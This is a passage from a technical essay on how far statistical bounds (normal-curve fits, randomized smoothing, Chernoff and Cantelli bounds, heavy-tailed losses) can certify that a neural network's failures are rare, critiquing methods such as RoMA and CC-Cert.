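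These intervals require no assumption about the distribution of scores. The method repeatedly cuts the input space in two and keeps one part at random until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count, then scales the result back up. It also shrinks each result by 1.4%, which puts the average result 1.4% below the true rate. By Markov's inequality, a single run then has at most a 98.6% chance of exceeding the true rate. Because that guarantee is very weak for one run, Marzari and colleagues take the lowest of 350 runs as a lower limit on the failure rate. The chance that all 350 are too high is at most 0.8%. Doing the same for the share of safe inputs gives an upper limit.

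The method doesn't make rare failures easier to certify. It shrinks the safe share by 1.4%, so the upper limit on the failure rate is at least about 1.4% even if the network is almost always safe. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁹ would mean shrinking each result by only one part in a billion, and keeping 99% confidence would then take about 4.6 billion runs. An evaluator who counted failures directly would need the same number of tests, all without a failure.

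### What a normality test can't detect

Levy and Katz argue that the Anderson-Darling normality test guarantees that RoMA's results are sound, because it ensures that RoMA never treats a non-normal distribution as normal. The test compares the share of scores below each value with the share that the fitted curve predicts. It is a sensible choice because it gives extra weight to differences in the tails. But the highest of 1,000 normal scores is usually only a little over three standard deviations above the mean, and the test can't check the curve beyond the highest score.

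In the running example, scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, failure begins at 100, and a rare phrase pushes one use in 100,000 past the threshold. Suppose these failing scores form a separate clump just above 100 and all the others follow a normal distribution. A sample of 1,000 scores misses the clump 99% of the time. The sampled scores then all come from the normal distribution, so the test is as likely to pass them as if the clump did not exist, and the fitted failure rate is again 10,000 times too low.

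RoMA's way of scoring could easily produce a clump like this. Each score is the highest confidence in any of nine wrong labels. For a picture of a cat, the wrong label with the highest confidence might be "dog" in nearly every copy, and those scores might closely follow a bell curve. A rare combination of changes might instead trigger the label "frog" with high confidence, and nobody could predict this from the "dog" scores.

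Even a sample that includes a failure may not reveal the problem. If one of the 1,000 scores lands just above 100, the standard deviation rises by less than 2%, and the scores will usually still pass the Anderson-Darling test because a single score has little weight. RoMA would then report a failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ from a sample in which one copy in 1,000 had failed. The published algorithm does not count failures separately, but doing so would take almost no extra work and would catch this error.

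A better normality test would not solve the problem, because no test can detect the clump unless the sample includes a score from it. With 1,000 samples, the chance of that is only 1%. Getting a 95% chance takes about 300,000 samples, or about 3 billion for a clump with a probability of 10⁻⁹. Checking the shape of the curve that far out therefore takes about as many samples as counting failures, so an evaluator who had that many wouldn't need the curve.

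Confidence scores are never exactly normal, because they can't go below 0 or above 1, while a normal curve has no limits. This makes little numerical difference in the first published example, where a score of 1 is 8.5 standard deviations above the mean and the normal curve puts only about 10⁻¹⁷ of its probability beyond it. But with enough samples, the test would reject every set of confidence scores, so passing it shows only that the sample was too small to reveal that the scores aren't normal. An evaluator who collects fewer samples therefore has a better chance of passing, which is a bad incentive in a certification scheme.

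*Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* also warns that unwarranted assumptions about the exact shape of a distribution can be particularly dangerous. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, argue that methods based on approximations can miss critical failures and make a network look more robust than it is. They recommend exact statistical tests, which don't assume a normal curve but still need the large number of samples that rare failures require.

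### Sampling error when the scores really are normal

Even if the scores are exactly normal, RoMA reports Q(z) as if the sample mean and standard deviation were the true ones. The noncentral t-distribution, which describes how the estimated distance z varies from sample to sample, gives an exact upper limit. *A Note on Computing Extreme Tail Probabilities of the Noncentral T Distribution* (2013) mentions this use under the name "one-sided tolerance limits".

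A simple formula is close enough here. The standard error of z, which measures how far the estimate typically is from the true distance, is about

√((1 + z²/2)/n)

For z = 6 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.138. At 95% confidence, the true distance could be as low as 5.77 (6 − 1.645 × 0.138). Q(5.77) is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, so the upper limit on the failure rate is only about four times the best estimate.

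| Scores in the sample | 95% upper limit when the estimate is 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

An evaluator with 1,000 normally distributed scores could certify a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence if the threshold were 6.23 estimated standard deviations above the mean instead of 6. If the normal curve were right, certifying rare failure rates would take few scores.

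The error is larger when the scores need a Box-Cox transformation, as most did on CIFAR-10, because the evaluator also has to estimate λ. A small change in λ hardly affects the middle of the distribution but moves the far tail a lot. Suppose 1,000 scores had the same spread as those in the published Box-Cox example, with the threshold six standard deviations above the mean after the transformation. The 95% upper limit would then be roughly 6 × 10⁻⁸, or 60 times the best estimate. The published method does not account for this error.

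Both errors are still much smaller than the factor of 10,000 from the undetected clump. They also shrink steadily as the evaluator collects more scores, and their size is easy to calculate. But the evaluator can't tell from the sample how large the error from a wrong tail shape might be.

### The authors' caveats and fallback procedures

Levy and Perl acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They write that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic region of failures, and the method would then falsely certify an unsafe system. That risk is hard to reconcile with their calling the result a "definitive, auditable upper bound". They also note that the tools are still academic and not adopted by industry, and that the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the tested range.

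They also warn that a regulator might choose a range of changes that does not match the real hazards. The distribution of changes within the range matters too. RoMA normally draws them uniformly at random, but a scratch on a lens affects neighbouring parts of a picture together. For cases where the true distribution is unknown, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a more cautious measure, the network's robustness under the distribution that makes it fail most often. The search for that distribution uses mixtures of normal distributions, so the result is the worst case only among the distributions that such mixtures can represent and the search can find.

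If the normality test fails, Levy and Katz suggest taking more samples or trying other pictures. More samples will help if the test failed by chance, but if the scores aren't normal, more samples make another failure more likely. If other pictures are tried, the final result describes only the pictures that passed.

Levy and Perl offer two fallbacks. One is to narrow the range of changes until the scores look normally distributed, certify the system for that range and state clearly what the certificate leaves out. For a language model, they suggest replacing typing errors with changes to the numbers that represent the words, because the scores are then usually normal, but users will still make typing errors. A developer who chooses the range after seeing which ones pass can certify the system for the changes that are easiest to certify instead of the ones users are likely to make.

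The other fallback is to test every possible change, which removes the need for a normal curve. This worked for single typing errors because a sentence of 100 letters has only 2,500 variants with one wrong letter, and a computer can test them all. With two wrong letters there are about 3 million variants, and with three about 2.5 billion.

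## When can a Gaussian or Chernoff bound on a model's behaviour be trusted?

A Gaussian or Chernoff bound is reliable if the evaluator knows everything that goes into it, or estimates the unknown parts with a valid margin of error. If the evaluator estimates a part from samples without such a margin, the bound can come out close to zero for a system that fails once in 10,000 uses. RoMA relies on a normal curve, and a thousand scores are too few to check its fit in the far tail. Other methods use the normal curve only for noise that the evaluator generates, so the evaluator knows its tail exactly.

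### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier more stable by running it on many noisy copies of a picture and returning the most common label. Each copy has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ added to every colour value. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out how much an attacker would have to alter the picture to change that label. They measure the alteration as a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 could move one value from 0 to 1 or shift 1,000 values by about 0.03 each.

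Suppose the classifier gives some other label on a share q of the noisy copies, and let z be the number of standard deviations at which Q(z) = q. An attacker now moves the picture by a distance r. The noisy copies follow the same bell curve as before, shifted by r/σ standard deviations. The attacker gains most if the pictures with other labels are exactly those beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, because those are the pictures whose probability the shift raises by the largest factor. The boundary starts z standard deviations away and ends up z − r/σ away, so the share of other labels is at most

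Q(z − r/σ)

If the input changes by a distance r less than zσ, fewer than half of the noisy copies get another label, so the majority label stays the same. The distance R = zσ is the certified radius. If 1% of the noisy copies of the original input get another label, z is 2.33, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.16.

The proof holds for any classifier, including a neural network of any size or one that answers at random. The radius cannot be improved without further assumptions, because a classifier with exactly that flat boundary would change its majority label just beyond the radius.

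### The number of samples still sets the limit

In practice the evaluator doesn't know q and has to estimate it by running the classifier on noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues use 100,000 copies and the exact limit for pass-or-fail counts, at 99.9% confidence. If every copy gets the same label, the upper limit on q is 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ and z is 3.81. The certified radius therefore can't exceed about 3.8σ, even if the classifier gives every possible picture the same label and its true radius is infinite.

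| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Upper limit on other labels, 99.9% confidence | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7% | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.69% | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.069% | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8σ |
| 1 million | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3σ |
| 7 billion | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.0σ |

Certifying a distance of six standard deviations requires showing that other labels occur only about once in a billion runs, which takes about as many runs as certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by counting. Knowing the exact noise distribution lets us convert the measured share of other labels into a distance, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to measure that share.

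Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to process 100,000 copies of each picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *RRISE* (2026), which looks for a way to estimate the radius with less computation, puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet pictures like this at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. At Cohen and colleagues' speed, seven billion copies of a single picture would take about 89 days.

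More noise gives a larger radius for the same z, but it also hides the picture. The smoothed classifiers were right on 67% of ImageNet pictures with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. The best of them gave a correct label with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of pictures, and of at least 3 for 12%. (The summary table in the paper also lists 19% for a radius of 2 with σ = 0.5. That is probably a slip for σ = 1, since 100,000 copies can't certify more than 1.9 at σ = 0.5.)

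*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the computation by replacing most of the noisy runs with a quick check calibrated on a small set of pictures. For changes of up to 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of ImageNet pictures with 2,000 runs, while the quick check approved 56% with 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label. The guarantee is weaker because it no longer covers each picture separately. On average, at most 5% of future pictures will pass the check even though an attack has changed their label. The method also wouldn't help much with very rare errors. The calibration formula adds one imaginary error to those observed, so lowering the 5% limit to 10⁻⁹ would take at least a billion calibration pictures.

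### What a smoothing certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed system, which adds noise and takes a vote, and not to the original classifier.

It also protects only the majority label, which is a much weaker requirement than a low failure rate. Suppose a failure is a wrong label on a single noisy run, and 100,000 runs on the unaltered picture produce none. An attacker who moves the picture by σ could still raise the failure rate to Q(2.81), or 0.25%, about 36 times the upper limit those runs had set. Keeping the rate below 10⁻⁹ after such a change would require a z of 7, and showing that would take about 5 trillion runs without a failure.

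Voting can make up for much of this. The chance that 31 noisy copies all get the same label when that label lacks a true majority is below 10⁻⁹. A deployed system could therefore make voting errors extremely rare with little extra computation, if it declines to answer when the copies disagree. But the majority label may still be wrong, and each certified radius still has a 0.1% chance of being too large.

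A smoothing radius is evidence that a model's answers are stable, but the evaluator needs separate evidence that they are right. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that gives the same label to every picture with probability 0.75. Every picture gets a certificate with a radius of 0.67σ, but the classifier is useless. Even a picture that an attacker has already altered can get a certificate, and the radius then protects the wrong label. The paper also warns that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to look.

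*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers keep a harmful request fixed, add noise to the picture, and have a second language model judge whether each answer is harmful. If most answers are harmless, the certified radius shows how much an attacker could change the picture without making most answers harmful. In tests on the open model LLaVA 1.6, the average radius from 100 noisy copies was about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and about half of the radius from 10,000. The limits in the table above would alone give 61% and 47%, so the number of copies probably explains most of the difference.

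Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius remains valid if the judge is wrong less than half the time, but the proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to err in either direction. Suppose instead that the judge never flags a harmless answer but labels 40% of harmful ones harmless. If three quarters of the answers were harmful, the judge would label 55% of all answers harmless, and with 10,000 copies the system would get a certificate.

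Even with a perfect judge, many answers may still be harmful though most are harmless. The certificate also covers only changes to the picture, and the researchers say that finding suitable noise for text prompts is an open problem.

### Noise with a known distribution

The noise may also come from the environment, such as the electronics of a camera. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) bounds the chance that such noise changes a classifier's label. The margin is the score of the right label minus the score of a rival. Existing programs can use a network's weights to compute a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin, as long as the input changes by less than a set amount. If the noise is normal, a linear function of it is exactly normal too. Its mean m and standard deviation s follow from the weights and the size of the noise, so the chance that the margin falls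 to zero is at most Q(m/s). For independent noise within known limits, an inequality such as Hoeffding's can replace the normal tail.

This calculation uses no samples, so the number of tests doesn't limit how small the bound can be. If m/s is 6, the bound is about 10⁻⁹. An evaluator would still have to add the probability that Gaussian noise exceeds the set amount, because the linear function may not lie below the margin beyond that point.

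The weakness is that a linear function is a poor stand-in for a deep network. Compared with an analysis that protects against every possible change, Weng and colleagues could certify up to 79% more noise for small networks and 33% more for large ones, and that was for a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, certified between 7 and 44 times as much noise as PROVEN on networks that read handwritten digits. They draw N random inputs, find the smallest margin and certify the network if it is not negative, where

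N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + 1)

Here ε is the limit on the failure probability and δ is the chance of a false certificate. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁵, N is about 25,000. Since the smallest margin is negative only if at least one input fails, the method in effect requires that no tested input fails. The exact formula for that case gives about 11,500 tests. The method works for any noise distribution, but for ε = 10⁻⁹ it would need 25 billion samples.

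With either method, the certificate holds only if the real noise matches the assumed noise. A smoothed system generates its own noise in use, so its developer knows the distribution. But a camera's noise may be correlated between neighbouring pixels or stronger in the cold, and even a small error in its assumed strength greatly changes a far-tail bound.

### A Chernoff bound estimated from samples

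The Chernoff bound requires the moment generating function, the average of exp(tX). For a pass-or-fail result, the evaluator knows the form of this function in advance. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a simple bound of this kind takes over 55 million samples to decide whether a failure probability is above or below 10%, to within a tenth of a percentage point and with 99% confidence. The paper's own method stops early when the answer is clear, and needs 4,246 samples if the true probability is 30%. Both methods are sound because they assume nothing about the network.

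Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, try to get far smaller bounds from far fewer samples. They want to limit the chance that a random rotation, change of brightness or similar alteration changes a classifier's label for a picture. Let d be half the gap between the two highest label probabilities on the original picture, and let Z be the largest change in any label's probability after the alteration. The label can't change if Z is less than d, since the leading label would have to lose d or more, or a rival gain that much. The Chernoff bound then gives

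P(label changes) ≤ P(Z ≥ d) ≤ exp(−td) × average of exp(tZ)

The bound is correct for any t > 0, but it depends on a true average that nobody knows. The method therefore estimates that average from 200 randomly altered copies, tries 500 values of t, and keeps the smallest result. It repeats this 30 times, using 6,000 copies in total, then takes the largest of the 30 results and divides it by 0.9 for safety.

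For random rotations of up to 10 degrees, the method certified 64.6% of 500 CIFAR-10 pictures at a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰. Pautov and colleagues point out that a pass-or-fail count needs at least 10,000 copies to reach even 10⁻⁴, and they attribute their method's advantage to the extra information in Z. Z does contain more information than a pass or a fail, but only about the sizes of change in the sample.

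Their theorem concerns the chance that the reported bound is below the true Chernoff bound. It depends on the coefficient of variation, C, which is the standard deviation of exp(tZ) divided by its mean. With n copies per round, k rounds and a divisor δ, the chance is less than

[1/(1 + n(1 − δ)²/C²)]ᵏ

With the paper's settings and C = 1, this is (1/3)³⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. But the theorem assumes that C is about 1, which the evaluator cannot know in advance. It also treats t as fixed, while the method chooses t after seeing the samples, which lowers the result further.

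### A failure that 6,000 samples miss

Suppose a classifier assigns probability 1 to its label, so that d = 0.5. A random alteration changes this output by 1 with probability 10⁻⁴ and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the true failure probability is 10⁻⁴.

There is a 55% chance (0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰) that all 6,000 copies miss the change. In that case, every Z is 0, every exp(tZ) is 1, and each round gives exp(−t/2). The largest t in the published list is 10,000, so the method gives a bound of about 10⁻²¹⁷¹, which a computer would round to zero. Taking the largest of 30 such results and dividing by 0.9 makes no practical difference.

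In the other 45% of cases, at least one round contains the change. Even with the best choice of t, that round gives a bound of at least 0.14, or 0.16 after the division. The method therefore gives either practically zero or at least 0.16, and neither is near the true value.

The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its condition isn't met. The true Chernoff bound is smallest at t = 9.2, where it equals 0.02 and C is about 50. Putting C = 50 into the formula only limits the chance of error to 98%. Bringing that limit below (1/2)³⁰ would take more than 250,000 copies per round instead of 200. The evaluator would then use 7.5 million copies to get a bound of about 2%, although counting failures in the same copies would measure the true rate quite accurately.

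The evaluator cannot tell from the sample that the bound is wrong. If all 6,000 copies leave the output unchanged, the measured standard deviation of exp(tZ) and the estimate of C are both zero, so the data look safest in this case.

Real classifiers often don't behave like this. As a picture rotates, the label probabilities usually change gradually, so a sample that misses the failure may still include some large changes near it. This probably explains why the method works on many pictures. But the certificate then depends on how gradually the output changes, and the evaluator would have to state and support an assumption about that. Gradual change is less plausible for a language model, where a single word can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

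Some of the published results also suggest the problem is real. When the researchers altered both scale and brightness, an ordinarily trained classifier got a bound on failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰ for 10.4% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 10.2% kept the correct label throughout a test grid with 20 settings for each alteration. If both figures describe the same 500 pictures, the classifier failed on this coarse grid for at least one picture where the bound implied less than one failure in ten billion random alterations. For handwritten digits, the figures were 13.4% and 13.0%. The grid may include extreme settings that random draws rarely reach, but for the bound to hold, the failures would have to lie in an extraordinarily small region, with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰.

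### Why the average is so hard to estimate

*Convergence of large deviation estimators* (Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette, 2014) shows that when t is large, the largest value in the sample dominates an average of exp(tX). Beyond a certain t, the estimate reflects that one value rather than the true distribution.

For a standard normal variable, nearly all of the true average of exp(tX) comes from values near t. The Chernoff bound at six standard deviations uses t = 6, so estimating the average directly would take billions of draws, enough to include values around six. The largest usable t grows only in proportion to √(ln M), where M is the number of samples, and ordinary error bars for the average are reliable only up to half that t. Rohwer and colleagues consider quantities with a limited range easier, because a large enough sample covers the range. In the two-value example, a 95% chance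 of seeing the change even once still takes about 30,000 copies.

The requirement is hardest to meet for the smallest published bounds. If d is 0.5 and Z equals 1 with probability q, the true Chernoff bound is at least 2√(q(1 − q)) for every t. For the bound to be below 10⁻¹⁰, q must be below 2.5 × 10⁻²¹. The evaluator would therefore need to establish from only 6,000 copies that a complete change of output is far rarer than the failure probability in the certificate.

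If no sample reaches the threshold d, the estimated bound falls towards zero as t grows, because each term in the average is exp(t(Z − d)) and every Z is below d. With t = 10,000, the published formula gives a result below 10⁻¹⁰ as long as every Z is at least 0.0024 below d. In effect, such a certificate shows only that none of the 6,000 copies came very close to the threshold.

### Certificate or extrapolation

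A Chernoff bound is a certificate if the evaluator knows the quantity's range or the noise distribution, and puts valid limits on anything still to be estimated. If the evaluator guesses the moment generating function from data, the bound is an extrapolation, like a normal curve fitted to scores.

| Method | Known in advance | Estimated from samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernoff bound on a failure count | Each result is 0 or 1 | Number of failures | Certificate |
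| Randomized smoothing | Distribution of the added noise | Share of other labels, with an exact limit | Certificate for the smoothed system |
| PROVEN | The network's weights | Nothing | Certificate if the real noise follows the assumed distribution |
| CC-Cert | Z is between 0 and 1 | Moment generating function, with no valid limit | Extrapolation |
| RoMA | Scores are between 0 and 1 | Mean and standard deviation of an assumed normal curve | Extrapolation |

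The range of Z is known in CC-Cert, but the range alone can't justify a tiny bound. Suppose a method tests 6,000 copies, finds no change, and reports an upper limit L on the failure probability that is below 5 × 10⁻⁴. A two-value classifier with a failure probability just above L would produce the same clean sample more than 5% of the time, and the limit would be wrong each time. A method that assumes only the range therefore can't go below about 5 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, and counting failures already gives that limit. To do better, the evaluator needs another fact about the classifier, such as a proven limit on how fast its output can change.

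*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) still uses CC-Cert's definitions to train and compare compressed image classifiers, and reports up to 42% higher certified robustness than other methods. An estimated bound can be useful for ranking models, but this training directly reduces Z relative to d, which could improve the estimate more than it reduces rare failures. For a safety claim about one model, an evaluator could instead count the changed labels in the same runs, which would give a much larger but valid limit on the failure rate.

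## What does a heavy tail do to these bounds?

The Chernoff method gives no useful bound when the tail is heavy, and the chance of a score six standard deviations above the mean can rise from one in a billion under a Gaussian to one in a thousand. Bounds on the failure rate from counting failures still hold, but they don't bound the average harm, which may come almost entirely from one enormous loss.

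### Why the Chernoff method fails

A distribution has a heavy tail if M(t), the average of exp(tX), is infinite for every positive t. Its tail falls more slowly than every exponential, so exp(tX) grows faster than large values of X become rare. The Chernoff bound on the probability that X is at least x, exp(−tx) × M(t), is then also infinite for every positive t. At t = 0 the bound equals 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

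The Pareto distribution, also called a power law, is the standard example. For x above a minimum value m, its tail is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

With α = 3, doubling x divides the tail probability by 8, however large x already is. For a normal distribution, doubling x from three to six standard deviations divides the tail probability by about 1.4 million. A smaller α gives a heavier tail. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite if α is 1 or less.

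A lognormal variable has a normally distributed logarithm. Its tail is heavy but falls faster than any Pareto tail. Wierman explains in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* that multiplying many independent positive factors tends to produce this shape, because the logarithm of the product is a sum and the central limit theorem applies to it. The damage from an AI agent's mistake might be roughly lognormal if it is the number of accounts affected, times the loss per account, times the hours before anyone notices.

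The Student-t distribution is symmetric and looks much like a bell curve. Far from the centre, its tail falls like a Pareto tail whose α equals a parameter called the degrees of freedom.

### The comparison at six standard deviations

The table compares distributions with the same mean and standard deviation. The Student-t distribution has three degrees of freedom, the Pareto distribution has α = 3, and the logarithm of the lognormal variable has a standard deviation of 1.

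| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal | Student-t | Pareto | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0031 | 0.0082 | 0.0099 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0033 | 0.0037 |

The Student-t figures use the exact tail probability at k standard deviations above the mean, which is (arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²))/π. At two standard deviations, this is slightly smaller than the normal tail probability, but at four it is about 100 times larger and at six about a million times larger. It doesn't fall to 10⁻⁹ until about 600 standard deviations.

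An evaluator with 10,000 scores from this Student-t distribution would see about ten beyond six standard deviations and could count the failures directly. The normal curve is more misleading when the threshold is further out. At 20 standard deviations, the Student-t tail is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, while the normal tail is about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹. A sample of 10,000 scores would then have about a 77% chance of containing no failures. It would still contain evidence of the heavy tail, because about 31 scores would lie more than four standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.3 expected under a normal distribution.

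### What the mean and variance guarantee

Suppose the evaluator knows the mean and standard deviation exactly but nothing about the shape. Cantelli's inequality then limits the tail at k standard deviations to

P(Z ≥ k) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

where Z is the number of standard deviations above the mean. The proof uses Markov's inequality again, this time with a square in place of an exponential. For any positive c, (Z + c)² is at least (k + c)² whenever Z reaches k, and its average is 1 + c². The tail is therefore at most (1 + c²)/(k + c)², which is smallest at c = 1/k.

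At six standard deviations, the guarantee is 1/37, or 2.7%. Guaranteeing 10⁻⁹ would take a threshold about 31,600 standard deviations above the mean. In the running example, where scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, that means moving the threshold from 100 to about 316,000.

No better bound is possible from the mean and variance alone. A score that equals 100 with probability 1/37 and 38.3 otherwise has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and it reaches the threshold exactly as often as Cantelli's inequality allows.

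This two-value score doesn't have a heavy tail, and nor does any other score with a fixed maximum, because exp(tX) then has a maximum too. *Concentration Results For Heavy-tailed Random Distributions* (Bakhshizadeh, Maleki and De la Pena, 2020) lists bounded variables among the sub-Gaussian ones. But the normal distribution that bounds their tails may be much wider than the one an evaluator would fit. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a failure threshold of 0.7. The fitted normal distribution gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, while the Chernoff bound based only on the range is 49%.

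The true rate could easily be far above 10⁻⁹ even if the distribution is smooth rather than concentrated on two values. A beta distribution, a common model for quantities between 0 and 1, gives about 10⁻⁴ with this mean and standard deviation, which is about 100,000 times the rate under a normal distribution. A normality test would probably reject such a skewed sample, but knowing that the score is bounded would not have revealed the problem.

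### One value can dominate the total

Wierman illustrates the difference between light and heavy tails with a class of 50 students. If their heights add up to about 300 feet, the class probably has many tall people, because no one person could be tall enough to raise the total that much. If their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one student is probably a celebrity with about a million followers.

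For a large group of heavy-tailed distributions, including all those in the table above except the normal, the chance that a total of n independent values exceeds a very high level t is close to n × P(X > t), because the total is extreme when one value is. Bakhshizadeh and colleagues' replacement for the Chernoff bound includes a term of this form. To use their bound, an evaluator needs an upper bound on the tail of a single value, which is usually what a certificate is meant to establish.

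Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied the effect of missing data about the largest values. They removed the top 0.1% of each value's distribution, then estimated the chance that the sum of the values exceeds a high threshold. The true chance was about 10⁻⁵. For Student-t distributions with 2.5 or 4 degrees of freedom, the estimates missed nearly all of this probability.

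They then made estimates from samples instead of a known distribution. With ten values in each total and a true chance of 10⁻⁵, estimates for heavy-tailed distributions needed about a million observations to be as good as those for light-tailed ones with 1,000. With 100 values and a true chance of 10⁻⁷, even 100 million observations weren't enough for the heavier Pareto-type tails, and more than three quarters of the estimates were close to zero.

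Light-tailed totals are easier to estimate from a sample because they become extreme through many small increases. The total of ten normal values reaches a tail probability of 10⁻⁵ when they average only 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, and a sample of 1,000 contains plenty of values that high. This advantage doesn't extend to the probability that a single score passes a threshold above everything in the sample, which the observed values alone would put at zero for any distribution.

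### Failure rate and severity

When harm is heavy-tailed, a system that rarely fails may still have a high average loss. Suppose each use of a system has a 10⁻⁶ probability of causing a loss of 10⁹ dollars and otherwise causes none. The expected loss is 1,000 dollars per use. An evaluator who runs 100,000 tests will see no losses about 90% of the time, and will then measure both an average and a standard deviation of zero. If the loss occurs once, the measured average is 10,000 dollars, ten times too high.

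Counting failures works much better here. After 100,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is above the true rate of 10⁻⁶. The evaluator can correctly certify that failures are rare, but the tests give no information about how severe a failure would be.

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, compares the expected harm from events above a threshold K with K times their probability. For a normal variable, the ratio approaches 1 as K grows and is 1.03 at six standard deviations. For a Pareto variable with tail exponent α, the ratio is α/(α − 1) however high K is, which is 1.5 for α = 3 and 7.7 for α = 1.15. Multiplying a failure rate by the smallest harm that counts as a failure would therefore understate the expected harm by these factors.

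Taleb also argues that yes-or-no forecasts are not particularly prone to model error, while forecasts of the size of the harm are. This is reasonable for a failure rate obtained by counting, but it doesn't hold for one extrapolated from a normal curve, because that rate depends heavily on the estimated standard deviation.

Insurers care whether losses from AI are heavy-tailed. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, see signs that the tail is getting heavier, because the worst incidents have gone from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. This is weak evidence of a heavier tail, since the worst incident tends to get worse as use grows, even if the distribution of harm per use stays the same.

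Their concern about shared causes is stronger. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause losses for many customers at once. Those losses would not be independent, and their total could be extreme even if each one were modest.

Insurers have little data to settle the question. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls for a federal incident database because data on the frequency and severity of losses is missing. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes established models for losses that hit many customers at once, but notes that no record of AI catastrophes exists for estimating how strongly extreme losses are linked. It suggests using cloud outages and software supply-chain incidents as substitutes.

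### Why data alone can't limit the average

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that this problem with the average loss affects every possible method. Suppose a test of whether the mean exceeds some value gives a false positive at most 5% of the time, whatever finite-mean distribution the data come from. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, restate the result as saying that such a test also detects a mean above that value at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and answering "yes" at random 5% of the time.

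Knowing that losses can't be negative isn't enough to put an upper limit on the average loss. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) gives a short argument for this that works with any numbers. Suppose a procedure reports a finite upper limit B on the average loss whenever 10,000 tests produce no loss. If a system causes a loss of 2B × 10⁶ with probability 10⁻⁶, its average loss is 2B, but 10,000 tests miss the loss 99% of the time, and the procedure then reports B. The reported limit is therefore correct at most 1% of the time for this system, regardless of the procedure's stated confidence level.

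A lower limit on the average loss is possible, because unseen losses can only raise the average. Zhu and Duchi develop tests of this kind, including one that extends the Clopper-Pearson method from failure counts to any nonnegative quantity. An evaluator could use these tests to show that a system's average harm is too high, but not that it is acceptably low.

An upper limit on the average loss requires outside information, such as a maximum loss. If no loss can exceed 10⁹ dollars, the average loss is at most 10⁹ dollars times the failure rate. If 100,000 tests then produce no losses, the average is at most 30,000 dollars per use at 95% confidence. This limit is valid, though it is 30 times the true average in the example. An insurer can set a maximum by capping the policy's payout, but this limits only what the insurer pays, not the harm to others.

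A known limit on the spread of losses can also be enough. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, construct valid intervals for unbounded data that become as narrow as the usual normal-curve intervals when the sample is large. They need a known bound on the average of |X − μ|ᵖ for some p above 2, which has to come from knowledge of the system. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, points out that Bahadur and Savage's argument also applies to the variance, so an evaluator can't bound the spread from the sample without a further assumption.

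### What median-of-means estimators recover

If the variance is finite, a median-of-means estimator is much less sensitive to extreme values than an ordinary average. The evaluator splits n observations into k equal groups, averages each group and takes the median of the k averages. An extreme value distorts the average of its own group but barely moves the median.

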